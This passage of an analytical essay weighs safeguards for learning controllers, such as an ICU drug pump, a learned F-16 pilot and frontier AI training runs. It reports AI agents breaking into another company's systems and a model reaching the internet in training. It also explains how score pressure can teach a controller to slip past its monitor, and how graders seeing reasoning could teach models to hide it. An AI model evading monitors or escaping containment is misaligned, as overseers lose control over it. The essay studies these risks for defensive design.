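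Designers must also choose how cautious to make the trusted controller. Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, gives the example of a car that needs 24.1 metres to stop if its monitor assumes comfortable braking, but only 9.6 metres if it assumes hard braking. He would let the monitor brake hard, since it should rarely have to brake at all, and leave comfort to the other controller.

In practice, monitors need to check more than the outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues describe guards that check the system's surroundings, the network's internal condition and its behaviour. On the pump, one guard might check that the patient is an adult on no unexpected drugs, another whether tiny changes in the readings cause big changes in the dose, and a third whether the dose is within fixed limits. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because it might make them impossible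 to verify.

Updating a network can disable this kind of guard without anyone noticing. Some networks produce a confidence figure with each answer, and a guard can step in when the figure is low. But the figure isn't a probability, so engineers have to find the threshold by testing, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that they have to find it again after any change to the network. A guard that makes small changes to the inputs and monitors the outputs is more suitable for a network that changes every night, because it doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

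### When learning finds the gaps

A monitor has an enormous practical advantage, which is that it makes testing feasible. Suppose the learned controller gives 0.01 unsafe commands an hour and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. If the misses are independent of what the controller does wrong, the rate at which unsafe commands reach the patient is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 an hour

or one in 100,000 hours, which is the pump's top claim. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 34 years with a single pump. Testing the parts separately takes about 300 clean hours for the controller and 3,000 planted commands without a miss for the monitor. Being 95% sure of each part gives slightly less confidence in the total, but this is still a huge saving.

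This depends on the monitor being independent of the process that selects the networks. The pump's nightly update scores each candidate network in a simulator. If the monitor is running there, every intervention lowers the candidate's score, because the trusted controller holds the pressure less steadily. A candidate can therefore score higher either by giving fewer unsafe commands or by giving unsafe commands that the monitor doesn't recognise. Ofria's digital organisms got past his test in much the same way.

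| | Unsafe commands per hour | Share the monitor misses | Unsafe commands that reach patients, per hour | Monitor steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.00001 | Every 100 hours |
| Learning finds gaps | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 | Every 111 hours |
| Learning finds gaps and halves the unsafe commands | 0.005 | 10% | 0.0005 | Every 222 hours |

If learning exposes gaps that let 10% of unsafe commands through, the number that reach patients across 50 pumps rises from about four a year to about 440.

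The last row worries me more for the hospital than the middle one, because every figure visible to staff improves. The controller makes fewer mistakes and the monitor steps in less than half as often, yet patients are in 50 times as much danger as before.

 A hospital should therefore investigate when interventions become unusually rare, as well as when they become common.

The manufacturer can remove much of this pressure by scoring candidates with the monitor switched off and rejecting any that give unsafe commands. Evading the monitor then does not improve a candidate's score. Candidates may still evade it by accident, because a new network makes new kinds of mistakes. Testers should therefore plant unsafe commands that resemble those the latest version gives, not only those the first version gave.

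Some designs deliberately build in this pressure. Trapp proposes a "counter-player", a controller that performs as well as it can while keeping the safety component unlikely to intervene. The safety component gives it an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. This should help a controller that follows fixed rules run more smoothly. But if the controller keeps learning, the value also shows it how close each command came to being blocked, which is the information it would need to find gaps in the safety component.

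### A learned pilot in a fighter aircraft

The closest real test of this arrangement took place in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental flight software. Agents trained by reinforcement learning began flying it in December 2022. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at roughly 1,900 km/h. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

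In a simulated contest in 2020, a predecessor of these agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks that the Air Force's training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The agents had to follow those rules in the real flights.

The agents also had several safeguards. The X-62A's computers can disconnect experimental software when it exceeds flight limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the agents off. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

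This is good evidence that engineers can change a learned controller often and still fly it safely under supervision, but weak evidence about how the agents would perform without supervision. Even if no pilot had needed to step in on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The agents also learned on the ground, so each flight tested a fixed version.

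### Why patients are harder to protect

Since 2014, many F-16s have also carried a monitor that works without a safety pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The aircraft system works so well because the physics of the aircraft is well understood and the same manoeuvre, pulling up, is right nearly every time. Intensive care has no equivalent manoeuvre, because patients need different doses and the trusted controller has to know whether to raise or lower each one.

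The set *R* also differs from patient to patient. The pump's monitor switches at 75 because its designers assumed that a new dose takes two minutes to work. If a patient has poor circulation and the dose takes five minutes, his pressure will reach about 125 before it stops rising. The designers could assume five minutes for everybody, but then the monitor would have to switch at 45, which is below the lower safety limit. The trusted controller would then take over every time the pressure rose that quickly, even if the patient had only coughed, and the learned controller would be switched off much of the time.

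A monitor can also fail at the same time as the controller it checks if both rely on the same sensor. An arterial pressure sensor, for example, must be level with the heart. If it slips 30 centimetres below that level, it reads about 22 mmHg too high, so a dangerous pressure of 48 mmHg appears as a healthy 70. The learned controller, the trusted controller and the monitor would all receive the same wrong number. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against such shared inputs. A separate cuff on the patient's arm would help, although it measures only every few minutes.

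In medicine, monitors seem most useful for hazards that hardly depend on the patient, such as a tenfold overdose, an empty syringe or a sensor that has come loose. They give much less protection against a dose that is reasonable for most patients but wrong for the one being treated.

### Authority in stages

Since no test before release settles these questions, a hospital would have to give the pump control gradually. The table shows one way to do this, using figures that no regulator has set. Each stage needs conditions for taking control away from the pump as well as for giving it more.

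| Stage | What the learned controller does | To enter | To withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculates doses that the pump ignores | It passes verification, and the flight recorder works | Unsafe doses exceed one in 100 hours |
| Advice | Suggests doses that a nurse can accept or reject | 300 hours of silent running without an unsafe dose | Nurses reject far more suggestions than before, or almost none |
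| Supervised control | Changes the dose in a narrow range, with a nurse at the bedside | The monitor blocks 3,000 planted commands without a miss | An unsafe command gets past the monitor |
| Bounded control | Changes the dose in a wider but fixed range, with a nurse nearby | 3,000 hours of supervised control without an unsafe command getting through | The same, or interventions rise or fall sharply, or the patient leaves the operating envelope |

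Limiting a pump to giving advice is less safe than it sounds. If it suggests a dose every minute, a nurse has to make 60 decisions an hour, and few nurses would think hard about each one. Trapp asks whether you would admit to clicking "approved" without reading. If nurses reject almost no suggestions, that is a reason to stop, because they may not be reading them. During the advice stage, the pump should probably make a suggestion only when the dose would change substantially.

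Type I changes can happen at any stage, because the tests already cover them. A retrained network should go back to silent running, but this need not interrupt treatment, since the new version can run silently beside the approved one. Trapp describes a similar arrangement in which a product's current release collects the evidence that a future release still lacks. Fifty pumps running at the same time can accumulate 300 hours of silent running in six hours.

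The later stages take longer. Even if all 50 pumps are in constant use, 3,000 hours of supervised control takes two and a half days, so a network that changes every night would never qualify for bounded control. The manufacturer would have to leave each version unchanged for weeks to get much use out of it. A pump given control this way would still learn from its patients, but in practice it would run a series of fixed versions.

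The hospital must also be able to take the system out of control at any time, even during a difficult night shift. It needs an earlier version or a trusted controller that it can switch to at once, and nurses who can still adjust the drug by hand. Nurses could lose that skill if the pump worked well for long enough, as Patriot crews lost some of theirs.

### Doubts about safety cases

A safety case can look thorough and still miss a serious danger. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

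Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Looking for defeaters is a partial remedy, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest also writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The reviewer should presumably come from outside the manufacturer, whose own staff may not try very hard.

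Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. In their view, most cases for the most capable AI models argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engineers instead make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of their evidence. Without that history, a safety case can become what they call "paper safety".

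This criticism supports the idea of developmental risk. If a safety case must explain how a system became safe, the case for an evolved controller must include its fitness function, the conditions in its simulator and whatever the score left out. An inspector who read that record for the incubator could notice that the simulator never included a loose sensor, which 10,000 hours without a failure would not reveal.

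Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply describes good practice convincingly, but it doesn't show that companies in a hurry will follow it.

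Even a well-made safety case leaves some doubt. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude that some uncertainty is unavoidable in complex systems and surroundings, and that developers should be open about how strong their claims are. Experienced practitioners at a workshop described in *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) found important gaps in data management, in explaining what AI systems do and in how people work with them, all of which the pump's safety case depends on.

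### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. The proposal didn't cover firms that build products on those models, such as a pump maker. But training should have its own safety case when a model can use tools and reach other computers while its weights are still changing.

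In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

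Pausing when in doubt is a sound rule for withdrawing control, but an hour is a long time for an agent that can copy files or attack another computer in seconds.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning runs in general. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

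- Developers should clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and should track how often models recognise that they are being tested.
- They should attack their own containment with models from the current training run and fix any gaps they find.
- They should monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

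The transcripts are a simple version of Yudkowsky's flight recorder. They show what an agent did, but not enough to rebuild its exact state.

Another guideline addresses the same problem as the pump's monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model during training. If the graders saw it, the model could earn a better score by leaving out suspicious thoughts, and the monitors would lose that evidence.

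The guidelines don't apply to models in use, inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. These stages resemble the pump's, with more access at each one. OpenAI also concluded that it should train its most capable models without live internet access.

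*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a flaw in the network's configuration. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

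A Simplex monitor needs that independence too. But all these accounts come from OpenAI, which hasn't published a full safety case that outsiders could try to refute.

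## What is lost by keeping such systems out?

While the norepinephrine pump is being tested in silent running and then under supervision, nurses still set doses by hand, and they make mistakes too. Anyone who wants to keep learning systems out of intensive care has to count the patients who die under current practice. Deaths that a better controller would have prevented are as serious as those caused by a bad update, though nobody holds an inquiry into them.

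### How often people get it wrong

In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults*, Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 2,428 patients who died in hospital or were moved to intensive care at 29 American teaching hospitals in 2019. Two trained clinicians reviewed each record and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of cases. They judged that such an error contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths, or 6.6%.

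These figures don't measure intensive care itself. As Colliver (2024) explains in *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults*, the study left out patients who went to intensive care straight from the emergency department, so many of the errors probably happened on ordinary wards. A controller that only sets doses wouldn't have prevented them either.

Estimates of diagnostic error also depend on who looks for errors and how. *Reducing Diagnostic Errors in Critical Illness* puts the rate of harmful diagnostic errors among general medical patients at around 0.7%. A Swiss review of 347 such patients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found them in 12%.

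Drug errors are closer to what the pump does. *Supratherapeutic drug concentration triggers* cites earlier studies in which intensive care patients suffered 10 to 106 harmful drug events per 1,000 patient-days. Of these, 20% to 68% were preventable, and about a fifth of the preventable ones came from wrong doses. In a full 20-bed unit, that would mean 3 to 105 harmful dosing mistakes a year. The pump's safety case compares it with nurses, so its manufacturer would need a much more precise figure, ideally from the hospital that will use the pump.

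Puxty, van Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and mitigating medication errors associated with patient harm*, reviewed 48 studies and concluded that staff and existing systems intercept most drug errors in intensive care. Only 1–5% of the errors cause serious or life-threatening harm. A pharmacist can query a prescription before a nurse gives the drug, but nobody can query each change made by a pump that adjusts the dose every minute. A machine should therefore be compared with the whole team and its checks, which is a higher standard than a comparison with one clinician.

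### Frozen models get worse too

A frozen model doesn't adapt when the hospital around it changes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their alarm thresholds. All four got worse. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.80 before release and 0.75 from the seventh month of use onward.

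Its calibration, meaning whether a stated risk of 20% really is 20%, slipped sooner and further. Kopanitsa measured this with a slope and an intercept, which should be 1 and 0. From the seventh month they were 0.69 and −0.41. If both come from one fitted line, then

log odds of sepsis = −0.41 + 0.69 × log odds predicted by the model

About 75% of patients the model assigned a 90% risk of sepsis would have developed it, as would about 8% of those it assigned a 5% risk.

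Some of this decline may not be decay, because doctors who act on a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. The decline also tracked missing and late data, such as laboratory results that hadn't arrived, more closely than it tracked changes in the patients. A broken data feed needs repair, and a model that learned from the incomplete data might only hide the fault.

Other models have aged very differently. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted to intensive care in Hong Kong in 2018. One trained on data from 2008 scored an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.88 for one trained on data from 2017. The gap was much larger in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, where a model of drug-resistant infections scored 0.92 on data from 2020 to 2023 and 0.59 on the next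 year's cases. That year had only 60 cases, and the share of fully resistant infections had halved.

So frozen models need maintenance, some of them often, but that doesn't mean they should retrain themselves. Engineers can often repair calibration by adjusting just the slope and the intercept, and they could cap both in advance, like the incubator's two numbers. Restoring a model's ability to tell which patients are sicker takes retraining. But according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, the evidence for automated retraining comes largely from old records, simulations and synthetic data, with little from live use.

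### Counting lives

The argument against exclusion is most persuasive as a sum. Imagine 100 hospitals that together treat 100,000 intensive care patients a year, of whom 15% die. A learning controller that cut mortality by a tenth would save 1,500 lives a year. Now suppose a bad update reaches every hospital at once and raises mortality by half for two weeks before anyone stops it. The extra deaths are

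100,000 × (14 / 365) × 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 288

Since 1,500 / 288 is about 5.2, the controller still saves lives overall unless such updates come more than about five times a year. If the hospitals also lose the controller's usual benefit during the bad weeks, the limit is about four. No manufacturer would stay in business with that many bad updates, so on these numbers excluding the controller is not justified. Waiting three years for better evidence would mean 4,500 more deaths.

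All the inputs are invented, and the assumed 10% reduction in deaths matters most. No randomised trial has shown that a learning controller reduces deaths in intensive care. If the true reduction were 2%, the controller would save 300 lives a year, and a single bad update would cancel nearly all of that benefit.

The calculation also assumes that failures are large and brief. A 50% rise in mortality would be hard to see in one hospital, which would have about nine deaths in two weeks instead of six, but it would be obvious in the pooled figures. A 5% rise would add about 29 deaths a fortnight across all 100 hospitals, which is not much more than ordinary chance variation. If nobody noticed it for a year, it would kill 750 people, more than two of the large, brief failures combined.

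Releasing updates gradually would strengthen the case for the controller. If each update went to five hospitals first, a bad one would cause about 14 deaths in its first two weeks instead of 288. But this would slow the learning, and a 5% rise in deaths would be too small to detect in five hospitals.

Finally, in the sum, a patient the controller saves cancels out one it kills. Many doctors and most courts wouldn't accept that. A scandal might also lead hospitals to switch off automation that works.

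### When one failure is too many

A hospital can restore the old version after a bad update and keep saving lives for the rest of the year. It can also find out fairly quickly whether bad updates are too common. By the formula for clean trials, about seven months without a bad update would show with 95% confidence that they happen fewer than five times a year.

Suppose a learning system for nuclear warning somehow saved 1,500 lives a year, but its worst failure would start a war that killed 100 million people. It would save more lives than it took only if that failure happened less than once in about 67,000 years on average, and showing this at 95% confidence would take 200,000 years without such a failure. After the war, there would be no later years for the system's benefits to make up for the loss. For an uncontrolled replicator, nobody even knows what death toll to assume.

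Existing nuclear warning systems aren't safe either, as Petrov's false alarm showed. A learning system that made false alarms rarer might be worth more than any ventilator. But nobody could show that it had made them rarer, or that it would still do so after the next update. Tests on recorded data could support a modest claim about ordinary false alarms, but not a claim that the system would fail only once in 67,000 years.

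Air defence is closer to the hospital case, because a battery that shoots down an airliner does terrible but limited harm, and its owners can then switch it off. The harm is no longer limited if the country that lost the airliner retaliates.

### Letting a person decide

Doctors sometimes reject good advice from an AI and accept bad advice, which limits how well it works to compromise by having the AI advise while a person decides.

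*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, the model helped physicians, but they still did no better than the model alone. Both trials used written cases, so nobody had to examine a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that this is true of most randomised studies, and suggests that doctors may benefit more when the AI fits into the way they work.

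Wrong advice can leave doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were on their own. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when advice was hard to check. These conditions often occur together on night shifts in intensive care.

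A model's explanations don't reliably help its users. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a model's answer, and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't change this. The odds ratio was 46, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The physicians also rated the biased answers lower, so some of them apparently sensed a problem but couldn't correct it.

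An example shows how little a veto may achieve. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor rejects 15 of its right answers and corrects 3 of its 10 wrong ones, which leaves 78 right. Then a bad update cuts the AI to 60 right answers. If the doctor still rejects and corrects answers at the same rates, she rejects 10 of the right ones and corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones, which leaves 62. Her veto therefore removes 12 right answers before the update and adds only two after it. A veto is worth much only if the doctor can tell good advice from bad, which she can't do in the cases where the AI is most useful.

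People may also lose the skill they need to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres who began using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

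The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the season might explain part of the drop. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the result needs repeating. If other studies confirm it, it undermines both the pump's fallback and the advisory role, because both depend on staff who can still do the job by hand. Regular practice without the AI might preserve the skill.

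Letting a system advise rather than control has one solid advantage, because a bad update can't change the treatment of thousands of patients before any nurse has seen what it recommends. That advantage mostly disappears in air defence, where an operator may have 12 seconds to decide.

### Letting AI design but not control

An AI can also design a controller without running it. The AI may evolve candidates, rewrite its own code or learn from every hospital's records. Engineers then freeze the controller, test it and release it, and the AI starts on the next version. NASA's antenna and Google's scheduling rule came about in much the same way.

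This keeps most of what the search can discover, and it keeps the evidence valid because every clean hour counts towards the version in use. It gives up adaptation between releases. The calculation about the 100 hospitals gives an idea of how much is lost. Suppose a learning controller always cuts mortality by 10%, while a frozen one starts at 10% and loses 2.5 percentage points of that benefit each year.

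| New frozen version | Lives saved a year | Lives given up a year | Bad updates that would cancel the advantage of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 1,125 | 375 | 1.3 a year |
| Every year | 1,312 | 188 | One every 18 months |
| Every six months | 1,406 | 94 | One every three years |

The learning controller could cause five disasters a year and still be no worse than having no controller, but only one every three years if the alternative is a frozen controller that engineers replace every six months. Showing at 95% confidence that its disaster rate is lower than one every three years would take about nine years without a disaster, and by then it would have changed thousands of times. The table makes the frozen controller look slightly better than it is, because a new release can be bad too, but engineers can check two releases a year far more thoroughly than nightly updates.

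Freezing a system removes some of its capabilities. A frozen pump can choose among settings that engineers have tested, but it can't create a new one for a patient unlike any they foresaw. A frozen radar can't learn a new jamming pattern during an attack.

Freezing the product also doesn't restore a safeguard that the search dropped, so its testers have to look for things the score left out. They need to be independent of the designer, especially if it has learned what their tests contain.

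The arrangement works well for products that are easier to check than to invent, such as an antenna or a few lines of readable code, but much less well for a network with a million weights. In molecular manufacturing, the design may be the most dangerous part, as it is in Yudkowsky's scenario.

### If rivals deploy anyway

Even someone who accepts all this may feel unable to wait. In a memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and it set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by how fast AI is adopted instead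 of how reliable it is. The criticism is a little unfair, since the department also asks for measures of "mission impact", but it clearly puts speed first.

The argument depends on three quantities. Let *g* be what a country gains if only it has the system, *l* what it loses if only its rival does, and *c* what it loses through accidents with its own system. If *c* is larger than both *g* and *l*, the country should not deploy the system, even if its rival does. A missile battery that keeps shooting down friendly aircraft, for example, can help the enemy. If *c* is smaller than both, each side does better by deploying the system, whether or not the other does. Both then deploy, their advantages cancel, and each still suffers the accidents. Both would prefer an agreement to abstain if they could check that the other was keeping it. Checking would be hard, because a satellite photograph of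 a missile battery doesn't show whether its software learns.

The memorandum in effect asserts that *c* is the smaller number, but it gives no estimate of any of the three. A country that does not let its systems learn in service can still release new frozen versions every few weeks, so *l* is only what it loses to an enemy who adapts faster than that.

Hospitals hardly face this problem. If a hospital abroad uses ventilators that learn, patients at home are no worse off, and their doctors can wait to see the results. The manufacturer may want to hurry because waiting could lose it sales, but that gives patients no reason to agree.

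In nuclear warning and self-copying machines, accidents would also harm countries that had kept such AI out. If a rival's warning system has a 1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake, a country that copies it raises the total risk to about 2%, assuming the two systems' faults are independent. A country that expects its rival to take that risk has good reason to negotiate instead, and to make sure its own forces could survive a first strike so that it doesn't have to launch on a warning.
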